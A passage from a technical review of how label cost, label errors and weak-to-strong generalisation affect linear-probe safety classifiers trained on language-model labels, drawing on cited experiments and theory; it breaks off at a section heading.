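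- **Language models.** Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, paid about $0.001 per label when GPT-5.2 judged whether TikTok comments were hostile to immigrants. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) estimates up to $0.0025 per example for a self-hosted model and about $0.36 for the much more expensive GPT-5.2 Pro.
- **Crowd workers.** Hakimi and colleagues paid about $0.083 per label for the same comments.
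- **Experts.** For *KoBLEX* (2025), a Korean legal benchmark, legal experts received about $75 for revising or evaluating 80 items, just under $1 each. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) puts the cost of having an expert solve a graduate-level question at $58, for about 35 minutes of work.

Wu and Wei note that a label price would change only the last of the four steps, but they do not calculate the effect, so the table below is an illustration, not one of their results. It assumes that running one example through a model costs $0.00001 per billion parameters. For the longest examples in the experiment, 512 tokens, this is about $0.15 per million tokens on the 7B model, within the range that *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* assumes for self-hosting. The table covers the worked example and a second case, an error of 0.10 on *Policy violation*, which requires 220,000 labels on the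 7B model and 150,000 on the 14B model according to the measured curves.

| Price per label | *Truth*, 7B | *Truth*, 14B | *Policy violation*, 7B | *Policy violation*, 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $1.13 | $1.07 | $17 | $22 |
| $0.001 (language model) | $16 | $8 | $237 | $172 |
| $0.083 (crowd worker) | $1,238 | $601 | $18,277 | $12,472 |
| $1 (expert) | $14,901 | $7,231 | $220,017 | $150,022 |

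On *Truth*, the 14B model needs both fewer labels and less compute, so its cost advantage grows with the price of a label. On *Policy violation*, the 7B model is cheaper when labels are free, but the 14B model is cheaper once a label costs more than $0.00008, the assumed cost of passing one example through a model with 7.7 billion parameters. Many labellers are larger than that, so the option that needs fewer labels is cheaper at almost any realistic price. That option is usually the larger model, but for an error of 0.15 on *Truth*, the 3B model needs 8,500 labels and the 7B model needs 16,000.

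The table leaves out the cost of running the larger model for users. At the assumed rate, reading a 512-token conversation costs about $0.00007 more with the 14B model than with the 7B model, or $1,000 more over 14 million conversations. The team in the *Truth* example already has 10,000 labelled statements, which it can reuse with any model. The laws predict that it would need no new labels for the 14B model and 4,900 for the 7B model. Those 4,900 labels would cost about $5 from a language model, $400 from crowd workers and $4,900 from experts at $1 each. After 14 million conversations, buying more labels would be cheaper than running the larger model if each label cost less than about 20 cents. This comparison assumes that cheap labels are as accurate as expensive ones, and wrong labels can make the classifier worse.

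Harmful examples can also cost more than harmless ones, because real ones are much scarcer. The label law doesn't distinguish between the two, because Wu and Wei's datasets contain equal numbers of each. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) trained probes to detect spam using only a few spam emails. With 1 to 10 spam emails, using 1,750 ordinary emails instead of an equally small number raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on average. The gain vanished with 50 to 150 spam emails. A team with very few harmful examples can therefore improve its probe by adding cheap harmless ones, at least on an easy task like spam detection.

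Tyagi and Heimersheim also found that probes on larger Qwen3 models tended to need fewer spam emails, though not at every step up in size. This independently supports the main reason to prefer a larger model when labels are expensive.

### Which probe to train

Changing the probe requires neither new labels nor a new language model. On *Truth*, the simple last-token probe does better than the all-layer probe when there are few labels. With 32 labels on the largest Qwen2.5 model, its AUROC is 0.28 higher. The all-layer probe becomes better at 10,000 labels on the three largest models and at about 32,000 on the four smaller ones.

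The label law describes how the two curves cross. On Qwen2.5-32B, the last-token probe needs about 63 labels to bring its error halfway from the level of guessing to its floor, while the all-layer probe needs about 1,356. After that, the last-token probe's error falls more gradually and towards a higher floor. The all-layer probe probably starts slowly because it has many more weights to learn and could fit many accidental patterns in a few dozen examples.

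Wu and Wei predicted the crossing for the 32B model by fitting the laws for both probes to the five smaller models. They predicted floors of 0.065 for the all-layer probe and 0.077 for the last-token probe, with the curves crossing at 9,300 labels. The measured curves crossed at 9,100. The prediction was off by only 200 labels, but a rule of thumb of switching probes at 10,000 labels would have done almost as well on this model.

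In a broader test that separates the two methods better, Wu and Wei drew 200 random combinations of model, dataset and number of labels. They counted a choice as right if the chosen probe was the better one or scored within 0.005 of it.

| Method | Right choices |
|---|---|
| Fitted laws | 82% |
| Last-token probe below 10,000 labels, all-layer probe above | 68% |
| Always the all-layer probe | 61% |

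When the laws led to the wrong probe, its error was on average only 0.006 higher than the better probe's. A wrong choice therefore does fairly little harm, and a team that already has its labels can train both probes and compare them on held-out examples. The laws are more useful before labelling starts, or when labels are too scarce to hold any out.

The crossing point depends on which probes the team compares. Wu and Wei also tested a probe that reads one layer but learns how much weight to give each of the last 64 tokens. It overtook the last-token probe at about 3,000 labels on the 1.5B model, 1,000 on the 7B model and 300 on the 32B model. A crossing point measured on one model is a poor guide to the crossing point on a model of a very different size.

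### Crossing curves outside safety

Such crossings are common enough that Viering and Loog (2021), in *The Shape of Learning Curves*, warn against summarising a classifier in a single number, which hides whether it does better with few examples or with many. For *Scaling laws in jet classification*, a particle physics study, Batson and Kahn (2025) trained six classifiers on up to 1.2 million examples to tell sprays of particles produced by top quarks from those produced by lighter quarks and gluons. The ranking of the six changed five times as the training set grew. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each spray according to the most similar ones in the training set, was last with 1,000 examples but had overtaken two others by 30,000.

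However, the same neural network performed best throughout the range of data that Batson and Kahn compared. Their fitted curves suggest that another network might overtake it with about ten million examples, but nobody has tested this. Their comparison is good evidence that rankings depend on the amount of data, but much weaker evidence that fitted curves can predict when a new network will take the lead.

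Yan, Mohr and Viering (2025), in *LCDB 1.1*, studied learning curves for classifiers on 265 tabular datasets. They found that crossing curves cause problems for a common way of saving compute, which is to train all candidates on a small sample, drop the worst and continue with more data. When curves cross, this method can discard a classifier that would have won later. A team that planned to collect 100,000 labels would make this mistake if it chose between Wu and Wei's two probes after a few hundred. Extrapolating the curves does not reliably prevent it. Yan and colleagues cite earlier studies in which fitted curves often did no better than choosing the classifier that was ahead at the last measurement.

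## What do wrong labels do to the curve?

Labels from a language model are cheap, but some will be wrong. Random errors mean the student needs more labels to reach the same error floor, while systematic errors raise the floor itself, and more labels from the same labeller can't lower it.

### Random errors leave the best classifier unchanged

Suppose that a labeller flips each label with probability h, whatever the text says. Let p be the true chance that a text of a certain kind is harmful. The labeller calls such a text harmful if it is harmful and the label is right, or if it is harmless and the label is wrong:

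chance of a "harmful" label = (1 − h)p + h(1 − p) = h + (1 − 2h)p.

With h = 0.2, a text with a true 0.9 chance of being harmful gets the label "harmful" with a chance of 0.74, and a true chance of 0.3 becomes 0.38. Both move towards one half, but neither crosses it. *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* (2021) derives the general rule that the distance from one half is multiplied by 1 − 2h. This factor is positive whenever h is below one half, so a text that is probably harmful still gets the label "harmful" more often than not. With enough labels, an ideal student would make the same decisions as one trained on correct labels.

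The order of the texts doesn't change either, because the chance of a "harmful" label rises with p. An ideal student's AUROC is therefore the same with or without random errors, even if the labeller makes more mistakes on one class than the other. *Weakly Supervised AUC Optimization* (2023) reaches the same conclusion for classifiers trained to maximise AUROC directly.

Unequal error rates move the threshold. If a labeller misses 20% of harmful texts and makes no mistakes on harmless ones, a text with a 60% chance of being harmful gets the label "harmful" only 48% of the time, and a student with its threshold at one half would let it through. According to *Noisy Labels for Weakly Supervised Gamma Hadron Classification* (2021), an astronomy paper, finding the right threshold is the only difficulty that such errors cause. A team can find it with a small set of carefully labelled examples.

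All this assumes that the student is flexible enough to learn the true probabilities, which a linear probe may not be. For students that are not flexible enough, the guarantee in *Hypothesis Testing for Class-Conditional Label Noise* covers only certain training losses. These do not include the logistic loss, which many probes use.

### What a noisy label is worth

Random errors weaken the signal that the student learns from. Suppose that a certain word makes a text slightly more likely to be harmful. If "harmful" counts as +1 and "harmless" as −1, the average correct label of texts with this word is higher than that of other texts by some amount δ. Random flips shrink the difference to (1 − 2h)δ, while the chance variation in an average of D labels stays at roughly 1/√D. The signal relative to this variation is therefore

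(1 − 2h)δ × √D = δ × √(D(1 − 2h)²),

which is what D(1 − 2h)² correct labels would give. A label is worth 81% of a correct one at h = 0.05, 64% at h = 0.1, 36% at h = 0.2 and only 4% at h = 0.4.

Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, state this formula and trace the factor to work in learning theory by Angluin and Laird (1988) and Kearns (1998). Their version assumes two classes, the same flip rate for both, errors that don't depend on the text, and a training loss corrected for the errors. It describes how mathematical bounds on the student's error grow, so for any particular classifier it is only a rule of thumb. Their experiments used translation and text prediction with corrupted data, so they don't test the formula for classifiers.

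If language models made random errors, even a fairly inaccurate one would be a cheap labeller. At h = 0.2, about 2.8 of its labels would replace one correct label, and together they would still cost far less than one label from a crowd worker.

### Systematic errors raise the floor

The *Sycophancy* dataset, in which an assistant agrees with a user's claim, can illustrate a systematic error. In one of Wu and Wei's ten phrasings, the user says they don't think the answer is a certain value, and the assistant agrees that it isn't. Wu and Wei's labels handle the negation correctly, but a labeller that overlooked the word "don't" would mislabel every example with this phrasing, a tenth of each class. The student could easily learn this mistake, because a single rule ("flag the reply if the value the user mentions is wrong") fits all of the labeller's labels.

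A student that copied this labeller perfectly would have an AUROC of 0.90 against the truth, or an error of 0.10. AUROC is the probability that the student scores a random harmful example above a random harmless one, with a tie counting as half. With probability 0.81, both labels are correct and the student ranks the pair correctly. With probability 0.18, exactly one label is wrong, so both examples get the same score. With probability 0.01, both labels are wrong and the order is reversed. The AUROC is therefore 0.81 + 0.18/2 = 0.90.

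Suppose the student learns the negated phrasing as easily as the other nine. If its error against the labeller's labels is e, its error against the truth is 0.10 + 0.80e. The next table combines this formula with the label law for the 7B Qwen2.5 model, which has a floor of 0.050 on *Sycophancy*. For the random errors, the table replaces D with 0.64D.

| Labels | Correct labels | 10% random errors, against the truth | 10% systematic errors, against the truth | 10% systematic errors, against the labeller |
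|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.44 | 0.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 10,000 | 0.071 | 0.081 | 0.156 | 0.071 |
| 100,000 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.142 | 0.052 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.140 | 0.050 |

With 1,000 labels, the two kinds of error do about the same harm. With 100,000, the student has almost fully recovered from the random errors and can end up more accurate than its labeller. The systematic errors leave its error rate at 0.14, nearly three times what it would be with correct labels. Between 10,000 and a million systematically flawed labels, the student's error falls by 0.021 when measured against the labeller's labels but by only 0.016 when measured against the truth, and most of that smaller fall comes in the first step. A team that tested only on the labeller's labels would see the error falling and have no reason to suspect a problem.

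### An experiment with injected errors

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the effect of wrong labels by adding them on purpose. They fine-tuned Laya, a model with about 395 million parameters that reads a message and picks one of several fixed answers, such as which department should handle a support ticket. The labels come from a pipeline similar to those used for safety classifiers, though this is not a safety task. A larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, wrote each message to fit a chosen answer. The same model then labelled the message without being shown the intended answer, and Khan and Misri kept only the messages where the two answers matched. This left 2,818 training examples and 1,065 test examples.

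Without injected errors, Laya's accuracy rose from 69.4% before fine-tuning to 74.3% with 143 examples, 79.8% with 564, 84.8% with 1,413 and 86.9% with all the examples. Khan and Misri then replaced some of the training labels with either random or confusable errors. A random error could be any other answer. A confusable error was always the wrong answer that models trained on the original labels most often confused with the right one.

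The table shows the results on the full training set. The third column gives the number of original labels that would achieve each accuracy, according to Khan and Misri's fitted curve. They calculated this number for the runs with 20% errors, and the other two values follow from the same curve.

| Injected errors | Accuracy | Equivalent number of original labels | Share of 2,818 | Share according to (1 − 2h)² |
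|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% random | 86.7% | about 2,600 | 93% | 64% |
| 20% random | 83.5% | 1,098 | 39% | 36% |
| 40% random | 78.1% | about 360 | 13% | 4% |
| 20% confusable | 79.4% | 455 | 16% | 36% |

At 20% random errors the formula looks accurate, and a run on half the training set gave a similar share, 34%. Some of this accuracy is probably luck, because the formula is for two classes and most of Laya's questions have at least three possible answers. With more answers, random errors are spread across several wrong answers, so the right one stands out more clearly. The same argument gives 49% for three answers and 61% for twelve. This spread probably explains why 40% errors did less harm than the two-class formula predicts.

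The result for 10% errors is also less reassuring than it looks. Khan and Misri's 95% interval for the change in accuracy runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points, which includes the loss of about 1.5 points that the formula's 64% would mean. Each row of the table comes from a single training run, and they consider only the order of magnitude of the equivalent numbers reliable.

Random label errors reduced accuracy more when there were fewer labels. With 20% of labels wrong, accuracy fell by 5.6 points when half the training set was used and by 3.4 points when all of it was used. The formula implies this, because losing the same share of labels lowers accuracy more where the learning curve is steeper.

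Confusable errors lowered accuracy by 7.4 points, more than twice as much as the same number of random errors. But the messages to mislabel were still chosen at random. Among messages with the same right answer, nothing else about a message helps predict whether its label is wrong, and the right label is still four times as common as the wrong one. With enough labels, a student could in principle recover completely. It could not do so if the errors affected every message of a recognisable kind, so the experiment probably understates the harm from such errors.

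It is unclear why the confusable errors were so harmful. It may be because they all point to the same wrong answer, or because the model already tends to confuse that answer with the right one. Khan and Misri did not test errors that always point to an arbitrary wrong answer, which would have separated the two explanations. They also used the test examples to find the most confusable answers, which may exaggerate the difference.

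The wrong labels also made Laya less confident relative to its accuracy. With the original labels, its average confidence was 6.6 points above its accuracy. With 20% random errors it was 12.3 points below, and with 40% it was 24.3 points below. Random errors should have this effect because they pull every predicted probability towards the middle, although Laya's training procedure also adjusted its confidence using some of the wrong labels. If a safety classifier's confidence shifted this way, a threshold chosen before the shift would catch fewer harmful texts.

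### How wrong are real model labels?

Khan and Misri estimated how many of the original labels were wrong by having a model from a different family answer all 1,065 test questions. It disagreed with 37 of the labels, or 3.5%. Interpolating between their runs, they estimate that the same error rate in training would lower accuracy by 0.1 points if the errors were random and 1.3 points if they were confusable.

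Real disagreements seem to lie somewhere between the two. The second model disagreed with the label on 33 multiple-choice questions and chose the most confusable answer on 16 of them. Choosing among the wrong answers at random would have produced about 9. The count drops from 16 to 11 if all the disputed questions are left out when deciding which answers are confusable.

Disputed labels explain little of Laya's remaining error, since only about 15 of its 140 mistakes were on questions where the two models disagreed. However, both labellers are language models, and any mistakes they share would not show up in this comparison. If Qwen writes complaints about billing in an odd way, the test contains the same odd complaints, and Laya gets credit for recognising them. The study is good evidence about the effect of the errors that Khan and Misri injected, but much weaker evidence about errors already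 in the data.

### Human and model labels on the same messages

Kazemi, Natarajan Kalaivendan and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic vs. Gold*, test this more directly by training the same classifier on human and on model labels for the same texts. They used 2,192 messages from WhatsApp groups in which Italian students acted out cases of cyberbullying. Experts labelled 30% of the messages as harmful. Kazemi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters, on up to 1,314 of these messages, using labels from either the experts or one of three language models. They tested every version on 439 other messages with expert labels and averaged the results over at least 45 training runs.

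| Training messages | Expert labels | Llama 3.3 labels | GPT-4o labels | Grok-2 labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 260 | 73.7% | 73.7% | 72.6% | 70.4% |
| about 660 | 79.4% | 78.0% | 76.4% | 74.2% |
| about 1,050 | 80.4% | 78.8% | 77.2% | 74.4% |
| 1,314 | 81.5% | 79.1% | 77.9% | 75.2% |

The gap in score between classifiers trained on expert labels and those trained on model labels grows with the number of training messages for all three labellers. For Llama, it grows from zero to 2.4 points. Part of the early growth is automatic because all the classifiers start close to 69.7%, the score a classifier would get by calling every message harmless.

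The later growth is more informative, because random errors should have made the gap shrink. GPT-4o disagreed with the experts on 17% of the test messages. If its errors were random, 660 of its labels would be worth about 290 expert labels, and 1,314 would be worth about 580. Based on the expert column's accuracies, the gap should then have narrowed from about 5 points to about 3, but it widened from 3.0 to 3.6. This rough calculation suggests that many of the errors are systematic. The evidence is limited, though, because one point of accuracy corresponds to only four or five test messages.

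A labeller's accuracy was also a poor predictor of how useful its labels were. On the test messages, GPT-4o matched the experts more often than Llama did (83.1% against 80.4%), yet Llama's labels produced the better classifier. One reason may be that Kazemi and colleagues left out messages for which Llama's output contained no label. When they counted these messages as harmless instead, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 79.1% to 77.6%, slightly below the result with GPT-4o's labels. Llama probably failed to label particular kinds of message, in which case labelling them all harmless would introduce a systematic error.

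Kazemi and colleagues also had the models write whole conversations for training. Classifiers trained on GPT-4o's conversations were 70.2% accurate on the real messages, and doubling the number of training messages raised this only to 70.4%. On held-out model-written messages, the classifiers often exceeded 90%, so they had learned well what the models label as cyberbullying. Wrong labels are only part of the problem, because the model-written messages also differ from the real ones in style.

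### Wrong test labels put a cap on AUROC

Random errors in the test labels, by contrast, lower the score of every good classifier, and more training data can't make up for this. Let a be the share of examples labelled harmful that are really harmless, and b the share of examples labelled harmless that are really harmful. A perfect classifier ranks every truly harmful example above every truly harmless one. Suppose we draw one example labelled harmful and one labelled harmless.

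| Labels of the two examples | Probability | Counts towards AUROC as |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | (1 − a)(1 − b) | 1 |
| One wrong, so both examples belong to the same class | a(1 − b) + b(1 − a) | ½ |
| Both wrong | ab | 0 |

Multiplying each probability by the last column and adding the results gives 1 − (a + b)/2. If 5% of the labels in each class are wrong, the perfect classifier scores 0.9025 + 0.0475 = 0.95 and has a measured error of 0.05.

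For an imperfect classifier, the relation is

measured error = (a + b)/2 + (1 − a − b) × true error.

*Differentially Private AUC Computation in Vertical Federated Learning* (2022) uses a formula to recover the true AUROC when data owners have flipped some labels to protect privacy. The formula works only if the errors are random, so that mislabelled examples get scores similar to those of other examples in their true class.

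Suppose a team tests the student from the *Sycophancy* example on labels with the same 10% rate of random errors as its training data. At 100,000 labels, the student's true error is 0.053, but its measured error is 0.143. Testing on the labeller's own labels therefore overstates the harm from random errors, which the student has overcome, and hides systematic errors that the student has learned.

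Random errors in the test labels also make the size law look flatter. On *General harm*, the fitted error falls from 0.072 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.009 for the largest. If 5% of the test labels in each class were wrong, the measured error would fall only from 0.115 to 0.058, and the average slope would drop from 0.41 to about 0.14. Label errors of a few percent could therefore explain the slope of 0.16 on *Policy violation*.

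### The flagged pairs in *General harm*

The cap lets us check how random the label errors in *General harm* are. A checking model flagged 5.26% of Claude's pairs, mostly because the harmful request seemed too mild or unclear, and Wu and Wei kept all the flagged pairs. They do not work out what this implies for the measured error, so the estimates below are inferred from their numbers.

Suppose that one label in each flagged pair is wrong, that these errors are random, and that the test set has the same share of flagged pairs as the whole dataset. Then a + b is 0.0526, whichever side the errors are on, and even a perfect probe would have a measured error of about 0.026. The largest Qwen2.5 model has a fitted error of 0.009 and a measured error of at most about 0.021, and the 32B model has a measured error of at most 0.025. Both measured errors are below 0.026, so at least one of the assumptions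 must be wrong.

Many of the flags may be mistaken. If all real label errors are random, at most 35% of the flags can be right when the largest model's error is 0.009, and at most about 80% when it is 0.021.

The other possibility is that the labels are wrong in a way that the probe can learn. Claude's instructions were to write each harmful request as a real person would type it and to "never announce the crime". This produces requests that look innocent by themselves. In one pair, the harmful request is "Their account numbers, please." and the harmless one is "Their auction numbers, please." The checking model read each request without its twin. A probe trained on hundreds of thousands of Claude's pairs could learn which mild phrases Claude uses when it has to write something harmful. It would then give requests with those phrases high scores even if most people would consider them harmless.

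If the flags are mistaken, the measured error is about right. If every flagged pair contains a wrong label that the probe has learned, the largest model's error against careful human judgement is about 0.035, nearly four times the fitted value. The slope then falls from 0.41, the steepest of the six datasets, to about 0.2.

The truth is probably a mixture, because many of the flagged requests are borderline and reasonable people would disagree about them. *Jailbreak* and *Prompt injection* use largely the same pairs, but they can't settle the question because their fitted errors for the largest model (0.071 and 0.041) are above the cap anyway. Wu and Wei stored the flags with the data, so a few people could judge a sample of the flagged requests to estimate how many of the labels are wrong.

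## Can a classifier outperform the model that labelled its data?

A labeller's systematic error raises the student's minimum error rate only if the student learns it. Some errors recur on a recognisable kind of text but do little harm because the student can't easily reproduce them. The student can then become more accurate than the model that produced all its labels. Researchers call this weak-to-strong generalisation because they usually study small labellers and larger students.

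### Which mistakes the student inherits

Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact account for one simple kind of student. It has unlimited labelled text, and it finds the weighted sum of its features that comes closest to the labels in mean squared error. A linear probe trained on squared error would be a student of this kind. The labeller's error splits into a part that the student can represent, which it inherits in full, and a part that it can't represent, which drops out:

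student's error = its error with correct labels + inherited part of the labeller's error.

Suppose the labeller's error is 0.10 and the student's error with correct labels would be 0.03. If the student can represent only 0.02 of the labeller's error, its own error is 0.05, half the labeller's. If it can represent 0.09, its error is 0.12, worse than the labeller's. Two equally accurate labellers can therefore produce students with very different error rates.

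A classifier may inherit few of its labeller's errors because the underlying language model represents the concept before it sees any labels. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, argue that a model that can write complicated code should also represent whether the code does what the user asked. The labels then only have to identify a distinction the model already makes, and flawed labels may be enough for that. The labeller's errors may also be hard to fit. When Burns and colleagues trained student models of different sizes on the same labels, the larger ones repeated fewer of the labeller's mistakes, although they had more capacity to learn them.

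Finally, a student may outperform its labeller if training stops before it learns the labeller's errors. *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) analyses a very wide student network that learns from a narrower one. On a scale where always predicting zero has an error of 1, stopping at the right moment can reduce the student's error to roughly the square of the labeller's, so a labeller with an error of 0.1 could produce a student with an error near 0.01. If training continues indefinitely, the student's error returns to the labeller's. The gain can be smaller if parts of the concept take different lengths of time to learn, because no single stopping point suits them all. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) similarly concludes that, for classifiers, the labeller must be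 accurate and well calibrated and the student should not train for too long.

### Performance gap recovered

Burns and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model on correct labels and used it to label new examples. They then fine-tuned a larger model on those labels, and for comparison fine-tuned another copy of the larger model on correct labels. This last model provides a ceiling. The performance gap recovered is

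(student's accuracy − labeller's accuracy) / (ceiling − labeller's accuracy).

If the labeller is 80% accurate, the student 85% and the ceiling 90%, the student has recovered 5 of 10 points, or 50%. A value of 0% means that the student only matches its labeller, and 100% means that the wrong labels did not lower its accuracy. The value is negative if the student does worse than its labeller.

This 2023 experiment used models from the GPT-4 family. On 22 language classification tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. On chess puzzles, students recovered over 40% when they were close in size to the labeller, but almost nothing with the smallest labellers. On reward modelling (predicting which of several chatbot replies people prefer), they usually recovered only about 10%. Reward modelling is probably the closest of the three to judging harm, since the right answer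 depends on what people think of a text.

Burns and colleagues also rewarded the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the labels. With the smallest labeller and the largest student, this reward raised the median recovery on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. When the two models were close in size, it helped little or made results worse.

Their students also learned some of the labeller's errors within a single pass through the data. On the language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on correct labels peaked recovered 15 points more of the gap than training to the end. Stopping when the students best matched the labeller's labels gave only about a third of this gain, so a team with no correct labels can't find the best moment to stop.

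On some of the language tasks, linear probes trained on correct labels averaged 72% accuracy, compared with 82% for full fine-tuning. When Burns and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on the labeller's flawed labels and then trained a probe on correct ones, the probe reached 78%. A team could therefore use cheap model labels for fine-tuning and save scarce human labels for the probe. But the probe would then need activations from the fine-tuned copy, and running this second model would take most of the computation that probes are attractive for saving.

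Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, repeated the experiment with openly available models, using labellers of 1 to 3 billion parameters and students of 7 to 9 billion. Over 15 language tasks, the labellers averaged 79.2%, the students 82.5% and the ceiling 86.3%, so the students recovered 46% of the gap between labeller and ceiling. Where the labeller was wrong and the ceiling model was right, the students were right 71.9% of the time. This supports the idea that flawed labels can bring out what a student already represents. *Trust Functions* (2026) still describes the remaining gap as persistent.

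### Ridge regression on random features

These experiments don't establish how the student's advantage changes with the amount of data. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026; a different group from Wu and Wei) answers this for a model simple enough to analyse. The model passes each input through many fixed random functions, called features, and learns one weight for each. A linear probe is similar, since the activations stay fixed and only the weights change.

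Ridge regression chooses the weights that minimise the squared error plus a penalty on large weights. The labeller learns from n true labels that contain random noise. It then labels fresh inputs, and the student learns from those labels alone. The student has its own random features and penalty.

The formula for the student's error has two parts:

- **Distortion.** The true function passes through two filters, the labeller's and then the student's. Each filter keeps a share s/(s + μ) of a pattern with strength s in the data. The effective penalty μ depends on the ridge penalty and on the numbers of labels and features. Distortion is mainly the squared difference between the true function and what survives both filters.
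- **Inherited noise.** The labeller has fitted some of the noise in its own training labels and passes it on. The student's filter removes part of it.

Suppose μ is 0.01 for the labeller and 0.1 for the student. The labeller keeps 99% of a pattern with strength 1, and the student keeps 91% of that, so 90% survives. The labeller keeps 50% of a pattern with strength 0.01, and the student keeps 9% of that, so less than 5% survives. If the weak patterns are mostly noise, the student's heavier filter improves on the labeller while preserving most of the strong patterns. If the weak patterns contain real information, the student loses most of that information too.

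Wu and colleagues then assume that the strengths of the patterns and their importance to the true function fall as power laws. Under this assumption, the labeller's and student's errors also follow power laws in n. The student can have a better exponent only if it effectively fits fewer patterns than the labeller.

| Labeller | Can the student have a better exponent? | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Size and penalty are the best possible | No | – |
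| Its error is mostly fitted noise | Always | The student needs a suitable penalty and enough features and labelled inputs |
| Its error is mostly distortion | Sometimes | The student needs more features than the labeller, and the true function must lie mainly in strong patterns |

With unlimited labels from the labeller, the student can outperform it only in the noise case, and only if the student has fewer features than the labeller. A "strong" student in this theory is therefore not always larger than its labeller.

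For example, suppose pattern strengths fall as 1/k², the true function is moderately smooth (r = 0.5 in the paper's notation) and the number of features is very large. A well-tuned labeller's error then falls as n^(−2/3). If the penalty is so small that the labeller fits n^0.8 patterns, its error falls only as n^(−0.2). A hundred times as many true labels would divide this labeller's error by 2.5 and a well-tuned student's error by about 22.

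In the extreme case, the labeller fits as many patterns as it has labels. Its error then stops falling, while the student's still falls as n^(−2/3), the best rate that any method can guarantee for such functions. The student can improve on the labeller because the labeller's predictions still contain the true function, along with fitted noise that a heavier filter can remove. The student needs at least about as many model-labelled inputs as the labeller had true labels. It adds no information about the function, since a well-tuned labeller would have reached the same rate.

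Simulations matched the predicted errors closely. The proof is somewhat weaker because it bounds only the absolute gap between the formula and the real error, and that bound may be too loose when the student's error is tiny. The ridge penalty also matters. Wu and colleagues cite an earlier analysis of linear regression without this penalty, in which training on a labeller's predictions did not improve the exponent.

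### Where safety classifiers depart from the theory

The theory's most doubtful assumption is that the labeller's mistakes come from random noise in its training labels and from its limited size. A language model that judges texts against a written policy may instead misread the policy. If it treats all medical questions about overdoses as harmful, the mistake follows a strong pattern in the data, and the student's filter keeps strong patterns.

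The theory also assumes that the labeller's training inputs, the student's training inputs and the test inputs all come from the same source. Examples that a model writes on request resemble real traffic less closely than this assumption requires. *Trust Functions* cites evidence that confidently wrong labels do much more damage when the inputs differ in this way.

In the theory, the student receives the labeller's exact numerical prediction, but many safety datasets contain only harmful or harmless labels. This may not matter much in practice, since Cunningham and colleagues' probes did about as well with such labels as with graded scores. The student's penalty is a harder problem, because the favourable results require choosing it well, and a team that tunes it on the labeller's own labels will tend to choose a value that makes the student copy the labeller too closely.

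### Students that fall back to their labellers

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, studied students that learn to predict text from another model's predicted probabilities. Their models had 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and they fitted a law of the form

student's loss = labeller's loss + F × (A/N^a + B/D^b)^c,

where N is the student's size, D is the number of training tokens and F depends on how the labeller's loss compares with what the student could reach by itself. As N and D grow, the last term vanishes and the student's loss approaches the labeller's.

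Some students in the experiments also beat their labellers, but only for a time. When the student was larger than its labeller, its loss first fell below the labeller's and then rose back towards it as the number of tokens grew. The published formula can't reproduce this lead, because its last term is always positive. Busbridge and colleagues' explanation for the rise is that a larger student has the capacity to represent everything its labeller does, and enough examples force it to match the labeller. Burns and colleagues expected the same pattern from their own method, with a recovery of zero given unlimited data.

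Improving the labeller beyond a certain point made small students worse, because they could no longer match its predictions. With enough data, training on real text always did at least as well as learning from a labeller.

Unlike most safety classifiers, the students that Busbridge and colleagues studied were trained from scratch, so they represented nothing before training. A linear probe also can't represent everything its labeller does, so by Li and Cai's formula it could keep its advantage however many labels it receives. A fully fine-tuned classifier is more likely to lose it. This prediction comes from theory and would be worth testing by training a probe and a fine-tuned model on the same labels.

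### Mistakes that labeller and student share

Goel and colleagues measured how far two models make the same mistakes, beyond what their accuracies alone would produce. With simple right-or-wrong answers to yes-or-no questions, their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

If two models are each 90% accurate and make mistakes independently, they agree on 82% of such questions, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. If they agree on 94% instead, the measure is (0.94 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.67, and they share 7 of every 10 mistakes rather than 1.

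In the experiment with 15 tasks, students gained less from their labeller's labels on tasks where the two models were more alike (correlation −0.85). Much of this reflects differences in accuracy, and the correlation weakened to −0.35 after controlling for them. This is still evidence that shared mistakes limit the student, although Goel and colleagues did not deliberately vary the models' similarity to test whether it was the cause.

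Models from the same family are usually trained on similar text, so they may make the same mistakes. If both the labeller and the student treat a slang term for a dangerous drug as an ordinary word, the labeller's wrong labels match a distinction the student already makes. The student then learns those labels quickly, so early stopping doesn't help, and the mistake can't be detected from the labelled data alone.

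Li and Cai prove a general version of this for their linear students. Each label is the truth plus the labeller's error, so if the truth changed by some amount and the error changed by the opposite amount, every label would stay the same. Unlabelled text can't distinguish the two cases, and comparing several labellers doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. They construct two cases with identical data where a student beats its labeller in one and loses to it in the other. Any method that tries to predict the outcome without correct labels will be wrong at least half the time in at least one of the two cases.

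Using a labeller from another developer is a sensible but only partial precaution against shared mistakes. Goel and colleagues compared 130 language models with others of similar accuracy from different developers, on two collections of multiple-choice questions. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Wu and Wei used requests from Claude and probed models from other developers, but Claude's mistakes may still overlap with those of the probed models.

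### Asking the labeller for several answers

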